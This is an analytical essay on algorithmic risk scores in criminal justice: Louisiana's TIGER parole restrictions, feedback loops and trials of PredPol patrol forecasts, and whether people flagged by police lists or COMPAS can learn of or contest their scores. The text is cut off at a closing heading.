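In Louisiana, whether parole board members defer to risk scores is now largely irrelevant, because state law uses the scores to limit who can seek parole. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) with a $1.75 million federal grant. It was meant to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend so that prisons could offer them addiction counselling, therapy and job training. The parole board began to see the scores in 2018. In 2024, state legislators abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August of that year, and barred existing prisoners from seeking it unless TIGER rates them as low risk.

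About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high risk scores, although some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Seven national experts told ProPublica, which investigated the law with the news site Verite News, that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large groups of prisoners from parole.

Calvin Alexander was one of those prisoners. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, scheduled for September 2024, prison officials wrote to him that his moderate score had made him ineligible. He had received that score partly because he had violated an earlier parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

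Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, had twice had his parole revoked, and had disciplinary reports for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. But his hearing was in 2021. The warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addiction and had kept taking classes after they could no longer earn him time off. One member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober and driving a truck full time, and had not broken his parole conditions.

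The comparison between Allen and Alexander shows the kind of evidence that no longer gets heard. TIGER counts facts such as age at first arrest, work history, past convictions and earlier parole revocations, but nothing that a prisoner does to reform himself in prison. In 2021 the board could weigh the warden's account against the score, but in 2024 there was no hearing at which to give it. Allen's success doesn't prove that the board was good at spotting prisoners whose scores were misleading. A reporter looking for someone to compare with Alexander would naturally choose a release that went well, and some other releases of prisoners with moderate scores presumably went badly.

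Even before the law changed, some board members treated the score as decisive and refused to release anyone with a moderate or high rating. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, gave more weight to what a prisoner had accomplished. Keith Jones and two other former members did not object to TIGER as one factor among many, but Jones asked of the new rule, "Why have a parole board?"

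The board can't release a prisoner with a moderate score, even if every member thinks the score is too pessimistic. It still holds hearings for prisoners with low scores and decides whether to release them, and in one respect its members have more power than before. The 2024 law also requires a unanimous vote in every case, where a majority used to be enough for some prisoners, so one member who thinks a low score is too optimistic can keep someone in prison. In 2025 Tyrone Charles, who had been in prison for three decades for an armed robbery at the age of 20, lost his bid for parole because one of three members voted no.

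A later ProPublica analysis compares Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office with the two years before them.

| | Two years before | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

Hearings fell by 60 per cent, to 714. At the earlier grant rate, those hearings would have released about 343 people, so the drop in hearings accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall in releases. The rest reflects a stricter board or harder cases. TIGER is only one reason for the drop in hearings. The law also requires three years of clean conduct instead of one. In addition, a 2017 reform had temporarily widened eligibility, and hearings had been falling since 2020 as the people it made eligible were released. The board's director adds that a larger share of the remaining prisoners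 were convicted of violent and sexual offences.

ProPublica could tie a smaller effect directly to the score. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of it. That count leaves out everyone whose hearing was never scheduled.

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, argued that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica objects that the number of cases the board heard had already dropped by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. That weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because the number of hearings doesn't show how many petitions were waiting. Even if there was a backlog, the board could clear it by hearing low-risk prisoners first, without turning the others away.

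The board's director also defends the reforms as the will of Louisiana's citizens, an argument that deserves more weight than critics usually give it. Elected legislators chose the rule openly, which didn't happen with the risk tools used in many other places. But they didn't set a threshold specifically for parole. They used the line between low and moderate risk from a tool designed to allocate counselling, where a person wrongly rated as moderate takes a class he didn't need. Now that the line determines whether a prisoner can apply for parole, the same error may keep him in prison for years longer.

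### Testing whether officials decide

The Dutch ministry is right that nobody can work out what an officer would have written about one particular man without the score. But researchers could estimate the score's average effect from the service's own records. They could compare officers' ratings of people just below and just above the 30 per cent line between low and medium, as Albright did at the cutoff in Kentucky. A jump at the line would mean that the label was influencing officers' ratings.

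The repair of autumn 2025 allows a second test. From then until the pause in February, prisoners got higher scores than people with identical answers had received in the summer. The test would compare officers' ratings of people whose answers gave a medium score before the repair with their ratings of people whose same answers gave a high score after it. If officers rated 30 per cent of such people high before the repair and 33 per cent after it, they were mostly deciding for themselves. A rise from 30 to 60 per cent would mean that OxRec was determining many of the ratings. The comparison would need thousands of assessments, which the service had even in those few months, and would work only if most officers hadn't heard about the fault.

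When OxRec returns, the software could have officers enter and lock their own rating before the score appears. It would then record who changed a rating, in which direction and why. Reintroducing the tool at some offices first would show whether officers put less work into the first rating when they know a score is coming.

Spanish police can't test how VioGén affects officers' decisions by withholding it from women in danger. But they could have a second officer rate a random sample of cases from the same interview and file, without seeing the score, and protect each woman according to the higher of the two levels, so that no one loses protection. The ministry would learn how often officers see danger that the form misses, and whether officers who can see the score raise the risk level in those cases.

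Louisiana's law leaves nothing of this kind to test, but the state could learn what it gave up by studying the board's decisions from 2018 to 2024, when it released some prisoners with moderate scores and refused others. If those it released reoffended about as rarely as parolees with low scores, the members were identifying people like Allen by using facts that TIGER does not count. If they reoffended as often as their scores predicted, the hearings were adding little to public safety, though prisoners might still deserve a hearing.

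The next tools may be harder to test because they don't produce a score. McClory Tiarks et al. (2026) examine current and possible uses of AI in the Probation Service in England and Wales, where court backlogs and overstretched staff make time-saving tools attractive. A language model could, for example, summarise a long case file before the officer opens it. None of the studies described here measured how that affects the officer's judgement. A summary could anchor an officer as firmly as a number does, through what it puts first and what it leaves out, but researchers would have no risk band to compare with the officer's final rating. An agency could test for this effect by giving officers the same mock file with one of two summaries, identical except that one omits a fact such as Lewis's stay in hospital. If officers with the shorter summary rate him as riskier, they have relied on the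 summary for their evidence even though the full file was one click away.

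## Do patrol forecasts find crime or repeat past policing?

A patrol forecast leaves officers more freedom than OxRec or VioGén does, because it marks a place and officers decide what to do there. But if the feedback loop is strong, the map will show where police have already been rather than where crime is highest.

### From crime reports to squares on a map

PredPol's software estimated how often crime would occur in each of its 500-foot squares. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the formula:

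expected crimes per day = μ + the sum of θω × e^(−ωt) over past crimes in the square

μ is the square's background rate, which the software estimated from the past year's records, and t is the number of days since each crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades. A burglary raises the risk of further burglaries, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Every morning the software recalculated the rates and marked the 20 squares with the highest rates for each shift. It used the type, place and time of recorded crimes and no information about residents.

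Suppose θ is 0.2, ω is 0.1, and a burglary occurs in a quiet square that usually has four crimes a year, or 0.011 a day. The next day, the square's expected rate is 0.029, more than two and a half times as high, but within a month it is almost back to normal. A busy square that usually has 12 crimes a year has a rate of 0.033 even with no recent crimes, so it still ranks above the quiet square the day after the burglary.

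This helps explain why the maps changed slowly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 62 per cent of the squares the software marked on a given day were marked again 30 days later, compared with 3 per cent of those a human analyst marked.

### How a forecast can confirm itself

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but by chance police have recorded 11 incidents in A and 9 in B. Each week they send their one spare patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and it would find five new ones in either district. After four weeks, A has 31 recorded incidents and B still has 9, so A appears to have more than three times as much crime. This can happen without any officer being prejudiced, and if B had started with 11 incidents and A with 9, B would have appeared to have more crime instead.

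Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a milder version in which police choose the district by lottery. A district with 55 per cent of the records has a 55 per cent chance of a patrol. They proved that when crime is equal, the split of patrols settles at a random share, with odds that depend on the starting records. If district A starts with 11 records and the other with 9, A would end up with between 44 and 66 per cent of patrols about two times in three, and collecting more data would not bring it back to half. Unequal crime makes the result more extreme. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second eventually gets every patrol.

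The correction proposed by Ensign and colleagues changes the data but not the forecasting software. If police send 90 per cent of patrols to A and 10 per cent to B, the police discard 90 per cent of the incidents those patrols find in A and 10 per cent of those they find in B. Suppose 100 patrols find one incident each, 90 in A and 10 in B. The police then keep nine from each district, which correctly shows equal crime. When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to simulations of PredPol, the forecasts were still noisy but moved around the true ratio instead of drifting away from it.

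The correction works only if both districts get some patrols. In the first example every patrol goes to A, so the police would discard everything they found and the records would stay at 11 and 9. PredPol marked the 20 highest squares rather than choosing at random. A department using it would have had to send some patrols to other squares to learn what it was missing.

### Oakland's drug records

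In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) looked for this problem by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, and comparing the results with estimates of drug use from a public health survey. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, the police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere. Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare the area with the most recorded incidents to one chosen at random. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the first and 7 in the second, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first.

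According to the American Mathematical Society, the simulated patrols would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar. That gap came from the existing records alone, without feedback. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would make extra arrests in the places they targeted, a feedback loop also appeared.

PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, and its representative told Mic that the company used "the most objective data available". In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that the study focused on drug crime because health surveys measure it independently, and that reports of other crimes also vary with police attention and residents' willingness to call. Critics had also objected that people do not always take drugs at home, where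 the survey estimates placed drug use. Lum points out that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors.

Oakland's records were clearly a poor measure of drug use, and the simulation shows what would happen if a department based its forecasts on such records. It is much weaker evidence about burglary, because police usually learn of burglaries from victims' calls and of drug possession from searches by officers.

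### When victims supply the data

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the common explanation that the earthquake model works better for earthquakes than for crime because seismographs are everywhere and record a tremor wherever it happens. Victims of burglary and car theft provide similar coverage for the police, because their calls do not depend on where officers are patrolling.

Ensign and colleagues found that victims' reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it, and their formula suggests that the remaining effect can be small. If victims' reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and the reports reflect true crime, the district with the 11 per cent rate would get about 54 per cent of patrols instead of all of them, when its crime would justify 52 per cent. Of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, the one with more would get 60 per cent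 of patrols when its crime would justify 57 per cent. These results from the critics' own formula are a good defence of forecasting burglary from victims' calls.

The defence assumes that victims everywhere are equally likely to call the police. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, but 70 victims report them in one and 50 in the other, the map will show a higher risk in the first, even if patrols add nothing to the records. The district with fewer reports may be the one whose residents trust the police least. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail when reports do not reflect actual crime.

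In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used real arrests to test whether predictive policing causes harm. Officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received 20 map squares each shift. PredPol's algorithm chose the squares on some days and an analyst chose them on others. The researchers assigned the days at random, and officers did not know which kind of map they had. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of days. Total arrests in each division were also about the same, or slightly lower on the algorithm's days.

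Inside the marked squares, however, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime in those squares, since arrests per reported crime did not rise significantly in any division and fell in one, from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent. If the software had used arrests as data, the extra arrests could have created a feedback loop. They say pessimism may be warranted about forecasts based on arrests or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

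The trial suggests only that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than an analyst's map did. Arrests could have been equally biased under both maps. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The trial could not have detected a feedback loop, because the algorithm and the analysts worked from the same division's records. Any distortion that built up in those records on days when police used the algorithm's map would have affected the analysts' maps too.

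The Markup (2021), a news organisation, obtained more than seven million PredPol predictions and found that they disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Crime may also have been higher in those neighbourhoods, so the finding does not show whether the forecasts were wrong. If they were, the people living there would be the most affected.

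### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues first tested whether the algorithm could predict crime better than police analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. To keep patrols from affecting the result, they tested each map only against crimes on days when officers did not have that map.

| Share of crimes inside the marked squares | Algorithm | Analyst | Squares picked at random |
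|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm did better than the analysts everywhere, and both did much better than chance, but at least nine crimes in ten happened outside the squares. The analysts did no better, statistically, than a map that counted the past week's crimes. The trial did not compare the algorithm with a map that counted the past year's crimes, which would have been a harder test because the algorithm uses a year of records to calculate its background rate. The researchers cite earlier studies on historical data in which statistical models beat conventional hot spot maps.

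They then asked whether patrols in the squares reduced crime, using 510 days of data from the three Los Angeles divisions. On the algorithm's days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At normal patrol levels, this would mean 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 per cent. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

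Mohler and colleagues got the 7.4 per cent by comparing normal patrols in the algorithm's squares with no patrols there. But CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime programmes, presents it as a significant improvement over the analysts' maps. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original trial, later conceded that the trial's estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

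The 7.4 per cent figure may also overstate the effect of the patrols, because the researchers assigned the maps at random but not the patrol time. Officers visited the squares when they had time between calls, and they probably had more time on quiet days, which would have had less crime even without the patrols.

Independent replication was especially important because five of the seven researchers held stock in PredPol, and two of those five, Mohler and Brantingham, had founded it. The other two researchers worked for the police forces in the trial. The article discloses all this, and random assignment limits how far researchers can bias a result, but the five stockholders still had a financial interest in the figure the company could advertise.

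### Shreveport and Philadelphia

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested their own forecasting model in a trial that RAND evaluated. The model used past property crime, juvenile arrest records and calls about disorder to produce a new forecast each month, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*. Three districts received maps of the blocks where the model predicted property crime, while three similar districts sent officers to places with recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special operations.

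The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that the programme reduced crime. RAND called the predictions "actionable (but not truly predictive)". The trial detected no gain from using a model to choose where to patrol, but this does not show that patrols are useless, because the other districts were already targeting hot spots. With six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain. The two commands using the forecasts also acted on them in different ways, so the trial tested how police used the maps as well as the maps themselves.

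An experiment in Philadelphia compared ways of patrolling small grid squares where software had forecast crime. Marked police cars seemed to reduce property crime, with the expected number of crimes falling by 40 per cent in the eight hours after a patrol. Other approaches, including unmarked cars, had no meaningful benefit. The gains were probably too small to affect crime across a whole district, and some results suggested an increase in violent crime, though from very low numbers. Visible police may therefore deter thieves from a small area for a few hours, but the experiment did not test whether software chooses that area better than an officer would.

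Small squares make such trials very hard to interpret because few crimes happen in them. Suppose the marked squares in a district would normally have 10 property crimes during a trial. Chance alone could easily make the number anything from 4 to 16, so nobody could tell whether patrols had reduced it from 10 to 7. *Was the pope to blame?* makes this argument about an experiment that it says worked "practically, but not statistically". Its explanation for the weak statistics is sound, but a fall that chance could have produced is not yet evidence that the patrols worked.

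### Counting hits in Plainfield

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the predictions that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Police visited the square marked by the software during only 129 of the 23,760 predictions. The reporters excluded those, leaving 23,631 predictions for which a police visit could not have deterred the crime.

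Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6 per cent matched a reported crime of that type at that time and place. For burglary the figure was about 0.1 per cent. These rates are low partly because the software made so many predictions. The city had only 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in the whole period, so even if each had matched a separate prediction, about 2.4 per cent of the predictions would have been correct.

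The share of crimes that the software anticipated is easier to interpret. It was 34 out of 336, or 10 per cent, close to the 9.8 per cent that PredPol's founders reported for Maidstone. The comparison is rough, because the crimes differed and The Markup used slightly larger squares to avoid understating the software's accuracy. But it suggests that the company and its critics were often describing similar performance in different ways. A forecast can anticipate far more crime than randomly chosen squares would and still send officers to thousands of places where no crime happens.

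Plainfield's police told The Markup that they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, and that the 129 visits were coincidences. Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detection systems, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code that made the predictions.

### What officers do with the maps

Officers in the Los Angeles trial could largely decide how long to spend in the forecast squares and what to do there. Commanders encouraged them to "get in the box" when they had time and to police whatever they saw there. In Southwest division, some patrol units spent nearly 10,000 minutes in the squares over the trial and others less than 1,000. An officer could use a visit to talk to shopkeepers, stop pedestrians or sit in the car.

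Officers may suspect people more readily because they are standing in a marked square. If Lewis lives in one, an officer might see his ordinary walk home as preparation for a theft. The Markup compared predictions with arrests in 11 departments and found that arrest rates in these areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. This is some evidence against a strong effect on arrests. However, most of the departments could not show whether officers had followed the predictions, and the data would not include stops that ended without an arrest.

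Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers routinely questioned the software's predictions, and that many believed they could make similar ones from experience. The city later stopped using the software. Officers may overestimate how well they predict crime, since the analysts in the PredPol trials did worse than the algorithm, but a department gains little from forecasts its officers do not believe.

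Others resist because the technology lets managers watch them. In Los Angeles, officers logged the time whenever they entered or left a square, so managers could see where they had been as well as how much patrol each square received. The sociologist Sarah Brayne interviewed the city's officers and rode in their cars between 2013 and 2018. The Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020) of her account describes officers trying to resist their managers' surveillance, and quotes her view that the department's use of technology was "mired in discretionary choices". Police and court staff elsewhere have put off using predictive tools or obscured the data that the tools collect. They fear that the tools will make their skills less valuable and expose them to closer supervision.

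*The ‘uberization of policing’?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) notes that advocates promise to automate police decisions, but it examines how officers negotiate with the technology in practice. The evidence from Los Angeles, Elgin and Plainfield gives little reason to think that patrol officers stopped deciding for themselves. The software took over more of the work of analysts, who had spent up to two hours a day choosing squares in Los Angeles and up to four in Kent. It did not simply repeat their choices, since only about 9 per cent of the software's and analysts' squares in Southwest division overlapped. Kent's analyst had looked closely at where known offenders lived and worked, whereas the algorithm used only the record of past crimes. Residents might reasonably prefer the algorithm's approach, because it directs attention to a place without starting from suspicion of someone who lives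 there.

Police leaders still chose what to forecast, which was the most important decision. With the same software, a department could forecast burglary from victims' calls, which protects fairly well against the feedback loop, or drug crime from its own arrests, which offers almost no protection.

### A trial long enough for a loop to form

Recent research has mostly refined the simulations. *FairSense* (2025) provides a method for testing how unfairness in an automated system develops over time, and patrol allocation is one of its cases. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares several systems in a simulated Baltimore, where police started out spread fairly evenly among neighbourhoods and were more concentrated about a year later. Such studies can compare algorithms under the same conditions, which would be hard to do in a real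 city. But *FairSense* assumes that police are more likely to discover incidents near the places they patrol. Its simulation can show the consequences of that assumption, but measuring how strong the effect is for burglary, drug possession or assault requires fieldwork.

A field trial would need to assign whole districts, not single days, so that each kind of map could affect the crime records of the districts using it. Some districts would use the algorithm, some a simple count of the past year's reported crimes, and some the squares that officers chose. Every district would get the same patrol hours on quiet and busy days, and would keep victims' reports separate from incidents that officers discovered. Surveys of residents would pick up crimes that nobody reported. The trial would have to run for at least two years and include several cities, because Shreveport's six districts were too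 few.

Before seeing the map, officers in the districts using the algorithm would also mark the squares they would choose to patrol. If their choices nearly always matched the map, the software would add little to what they already knew. If the choices differed, researchers could check whether the officers' squares or the software's had more crime.

Police could send one patrol in ten to a randomly chosen square to find out what they miss when they follow the forecast map. Suppose the records show four times as much crime in the marked squares as in the others. If patrols find six incidents per 100 hours in the marked squares and five in the random ones, most of the difference in the records probably comes from where police had been looking. If they find six and 1.5, the difference matches the records and the map is right.

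## Can people learn of, change or contest their scores?

Unlike a patrol forecast, a risk score is about a particular person, who may want to dispute it. To have a say over their scores, people need to know that the scores exist and what they are based on, be able to lower them by acting differently, and be able to reach someone who can correct mistakes. Many people on police lists have had none of this.

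### Who gets told

In mid-2013, two police officers and two other visitors came to Robert McDaniel's home in Chicago. They told him that an algorithm had predicted he would be involved in a shooting, as either the shooter or the victim. They offered help finding work or mental health care, and warned him that the police would be watching. McDaniel had been arrested for marijuana offences and street gambling but had no record of violence, according to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021).

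Being told about the list did not help McDaniel. His neighbours saw the police leave without arresting him, and some took him for an informant. He says people from the area shot him on two occasions because of this suspicion, the second in August 2020, and he believes the list caused the violence it had predicted. The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records, but a surveillance camera recorded the second.

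*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation, gives some evidence on whether this happened to others. It compared the 426 people on the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List with similar people whom the police had left off. Being on the list made no significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Listed people were 50 per cent more likely to have a recorded contact with an officer and nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although only nine were arrested for one. The police told the researchers that officers had used the list to look for suspects after shootings. The researchers doubted that the list had provoked violence but could not rule it out, and a study this small could easily have missed a few cases like McDaniel's.

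The police could not have visited everyone with a score. By July 2018, 399,412 people had one, because the department scored anyone arrested in the previous four years, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Every officer could look up the scores, and from 2015 officers also mentioned them in arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list only after a long legal fight, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*.

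In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office kept a separate list of 420 schoolchildren who it thought could "fall into a life of crime". Bedi and McGrory (2020), in *Pasco’s sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals*, found that a single D grade or a history of being abused could put a child "at risk" in one of the 16 categories the office scored. The office did not tell the children or their parents about the list. Even the schools superintendent said he had not known the office was using school data this way. The office said it used the list only to offer mentoring and other help, but families could not turn down an offer they didn't know about.

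John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, England, had to hire solicitors to find out whether he was on a police database. His local force, Avon and Somerset Police, had built an Offender Management App to hold data on about 300,000 people. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (June 2026), report that Pegram asked about his data in early 2024 and the force refused to answer. Months later it confirmed that he was on the app. It did not tell him until 2025 that he had a profile but no risk score.

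People's data can also be used to build a model without their knowledge. In April 2025, Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was working on a project, first called the Homicide Prediction Project, that used police and government records to study who might go on to kill. Statewatch said the data included people with no convictions and sensitive details such as self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used only data about people with at least one conviction, and that the project was for research. If it was only research, the project gave nobody a score to contest, but the people whose records it used had no say in whether the ministry should build such a tool.

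### Who can give a reason

The officers at McDaniel's door could have briefly explained what his score was based on, because the first version of Chicago's model had only two inputs. One was the number of people arrested with him who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of such victims who had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with him.

Later versions used facts such as age, past shootings and arrests for violence. By then, some police misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander told the inspector general that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3 per cent were confirmed gang members. Someone who asked either officer about their score could have got a confident but wrong answer.

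In Bristol, the reasons behind the scores seem to have been lost. The council and the police built models to score children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation, using facts such as school absence, mental health concerns and rent arrears. Council staff stopped trusting the scores after the police removed the council's data from the models. One employee complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. The council hired the non-profit Social Finance to review the work in 2023, but its reviewers could not find the source code or the list of variables. Gary Davies, who had run the team, said his staff never relied on the scores. But a young person who thinks a score affected how social workers treated them can no longer find out how it was calculated.

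Avon and Somerset Police says on its *Data science* page that all its models follow a framework that requires them to be "challengeable" and "explainable", and that an officer makes the final decision. The page also says that none of its predictive analytics assess how likely an individual is to commit a crime. Yet in its response to a public records request, *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), the force listed a model it described as "Risk of reoffending". The force may mean that the model ranks people without giving a percentage, but few residents would understand that from its website.

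### Whether better conduct helps

Pegram had no score because the police had not linked him to any offence in the past two years. Under that rule, a person can lose their score by committing no offences for two years, provided the police do not wrongly link them to one.

McDaniel had much less control. Under the first Chicago model, he could avoid being arrested with anyone new and wait for the old arrests to count for less. But he could not undo an arrest from years earlier, and if someone he had been arrested with was later killed, his score could rise even though he had done nothing. Chicago's later models depended more on conduct, but the department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had changed his life in 2016 would have had the same score more than two years later. Louisiana's TIGER has a similar effect by design, because it ignores everything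 a prisoner does to reform.

Pasco's scoring method could penalise people for being victims. According to *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), people got points for every arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. The sheriff's office raised their scores further if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Someone whose partner repeatedly attacked them could therefore raise their score by calling the police.

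Good behaviour did not stop the visits either. Rio Wojtecki, aged 15, had been arrested once, for stealing motorised bicycles from carports, and already had a probation officer. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about five months. More than once they acknowledged that he was staying out of trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was a target. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest when deputies said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". Both knew that the police were targeting them, but this did not give them a way to end the monitoring.

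The sheriff's office said its programme had reduced property crime. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest nearby police jurisdictions. The office answered, in the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, that some of those forces used similar methods, so the wider fall might support its claim. The comparison cannot show whether the programme reduced property crime, but the office would still have to explain why violent crime rose only in Pasco. A few families welcomed the attention, including two parents who were struggling with their teenagers, but most of the 21 families the reporters interviewed called the visits unhelpful or unbearable.

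### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez knew his score, found a mistake in it and got an official to agree, but the score was not corrected. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, describes his case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years for taking part, at 16, in a robbery in which an employee was killed. He had no disciplinary infractions in the previous ten years, but in July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

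New York's version of COMPAS used both a prisoner's disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, on whether the person appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes. The company would not reveal how much each answer counted, so Rodríguez compared his results with those of other prisoners. He found a man whose answers matched his except on question 19. Another prisoner had his answer to that question changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

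Rodríguez was lucky that fellow prisoners would show him their scores. A defendant in a county jail for a few days could hardly do the same research. The court in *Loomis* relied on defendants being able to check the facts behind a score. Rodríguez had checked them, but he could still only infer from other people's results that this answer affected his score.

Companies say they need secrecy to stop competitors copying their work. Wexler answers that courts can protect a trade secret by ordering the defence not to pass it on, as they already do in commercial lawsuits. The developer of STRmix, a program that analyses DNA evidence, offers defendants its source code on those terms and claims more than half of the American market. This is good evidence that a company can disclose its methods and stay in business, though DNA laboratories may be paying mainly for training and support. Fordham Law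 News' *Times Union* (2023) reports that the law professor Martha Rayner criticised New York's parole board in 2023 for using a tool whose workings prisoners could not see.

Disclosing the weights would not have been enough for Rodríguez. In September 2016 the rehabilitation coordinator wrote to him that the answer should be changed before his next hearing. Nobody changed it, despite his letters and a formal grievance. In January 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and told its members that the score did not represent him. They were able to grant him parole anyway, which is no longer possible for a prisoner with a moderate score in Louisiana.

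### What the Pasco lawsuit achieved

Residents of Pasco County had no procedure for challenging a place on the list, so some of them sued, represented by a law firm, the Institute for Justice. The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. According to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), which the firm published, the sheriff admitted that the programme had violated the Constitution because deputies had gone beyond the ordinary permission anyone has to knock on a door, interfered with family relationships, and denied people due process. The sheriff promised never to resume the programme, and a federal court can enforce the promise.

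The lawsuit did far more than correct one score, but it took more than three years. The plaintiffs received $105,000 between them, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*, while the programme had targeted almost 1,000 people by 2020. The admissions concern what deputies did with the list, so they don't settle whether a police force may score people in the same way and then do something milder, such as watch them from a distance.

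### When a flag replaces evidence

Drivers whom the US Border Patrol flags may never learn that they were flagged, even after police stop them. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the agency was scanning automatic licence plate reader records and flagging cars as suspicious because of where they had travelled. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) warns that such systems could replace evidence and human review as the grounds for a stop.

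Kyle Olson learned the real reason for his traffic stop only during his court case. Local police in Montana had stopped him, supposedly because something was obstructing his licence plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. A government document he received during the case showed that a Border Patrol agent had prompted the stop. The agent wrote that Olson's financial activity fitted patterns associated with drug crime, according to the 404 Media report of September 2026 that Cushing quotes.

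Olson found out because he was charged. A driver who has committed no crime gets a warning about the licence plate and goes home, and no court case reveals the document. So the people the system flags by mistake are the least likely to find out. American law lets police stop a driver for any traffic violation they see, whatever their real motive, so officers can act on a flag without having to defend it to a judge.

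It is unclear whether an algorithm picked out Olson. Cushing assumes one did, but the quoted passages describe an agent reviewing databases. Laperruque has a clearer example from immigration enforcement. An officer in Oregon testified that a raid was based on a lead from ELITE, software that estimates how likely a person is to be found at an address. The officer did not know what data the estimate came from. If a neighbour had given the tip, a judge could at least have asked how the neighbour knew.

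A flag could be evidence if someone measured how often it was right. Suppose that 1 in 100 drivers on a road carries drugs, and 3 in 100 flagged drivers do. The flag triples the chance of finding drugs, but 97 of every 100 flagged drivers have none. A judge who knew those figures could decide whether they justified a stop, but without them the judge can only trust the software or ignore it.

### When a formula is more open than a person

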